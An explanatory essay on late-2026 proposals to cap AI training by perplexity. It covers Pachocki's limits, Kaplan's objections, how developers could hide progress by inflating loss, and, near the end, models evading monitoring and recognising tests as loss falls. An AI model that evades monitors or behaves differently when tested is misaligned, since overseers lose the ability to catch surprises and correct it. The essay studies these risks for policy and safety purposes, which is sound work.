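AI developers could also limit how far each new model goes beyond those they have already studied. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what these abilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. He therefore does not claim to have found every hazard, and his proposal depends on catching surprises in time.

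Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

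The same drop in loss can take very different amounts of time. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models, measured on a sample of the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Crossing Pachocki's window would take about 11 months at the earlier pace and seven weeks at the later. The change of pace is uncertain. Mowshowitz doubts that it is a measurement error, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the sample was small. Tying each limit to a safety milestone, as Pachocki suggests, would at least stop a faster pace from shortening the time for study.

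The same step can also require very different amounts of compute, depending on the floor below which loss cannot fall. Suppose that ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 29 per cent, as in the earlier example. If the floor is 0.55, reducing loss from 0.70 to 0.68 takes about 2.6 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same step takes about 30 times the compute. Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a difficulty. A bridge designer who adds 20 metres to a span knows how large the step is.

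Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's combined score for capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the later o3 scored 149, also with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a cap on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Similarly, a limit on span alone in 1940 would have forbidden the George Washington Bridge and permitted Tacoma Narrows.

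Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some of the text it has to predict. A developer could make the change harder to spot by training a model to give one token in every 200 a probability 22,000 times too low, which would raise its average loss by 0.05. That would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier pace, or about four months at the later one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that independent auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden.

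Honestly reported figures can also mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company's method divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second model appears far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This is fairly easy to fix by testing every model on the same text and dividing its total loss by the number of characters.

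Kaplan's third objection is harder to answer. He argues that if a cap applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be 35 to 75 per cent of what it would be without a cap. He cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially once a cap had changed the companies' incentives.

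A cap could even make the steps larger. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap prevented them from using. If the cap then ended suddenly, or somebody broke it, a company could apply all the stored improvements at once. Lifting the limits gradually would reduce that danger. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as part of a wider agreement, because it would gain time and give regulators something to improve on, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance.

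Span is useful to bridge engineers because anyone can measure it, it means the same thing to every builder, and formulas connect it to a bridge's weight and natural frequency. Perplexity could be nearly as easy to measure and as consistent in meaning if models were tested on a shared text and outside auditors checked the results. But nobody has equivalent formulas for working out which abilities a model will have at a new perplexity value.

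Perplexity could still show when a model is beyond the range a developer has experience with. A loss lower than that of any model studied so far would be a good reason to repeat the hazard analysis and restrict the model's use at first. A large increase in reinforcement learning, or in the number of agents working together, should prompt the same steps even if loss stays the same. Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

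The ability to evade monitoring has no close parallel in bridges, because making a bridge heavier does not make a strain gauge less accurate. Pachocki expects that, as loss falls into his window, current auditing methods will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. Developers would then rely on monitoring to catch surprises just as it became less reliable, so they would need to check the monitoring itself before each step, for example by planting known faults and counting how many it detects.
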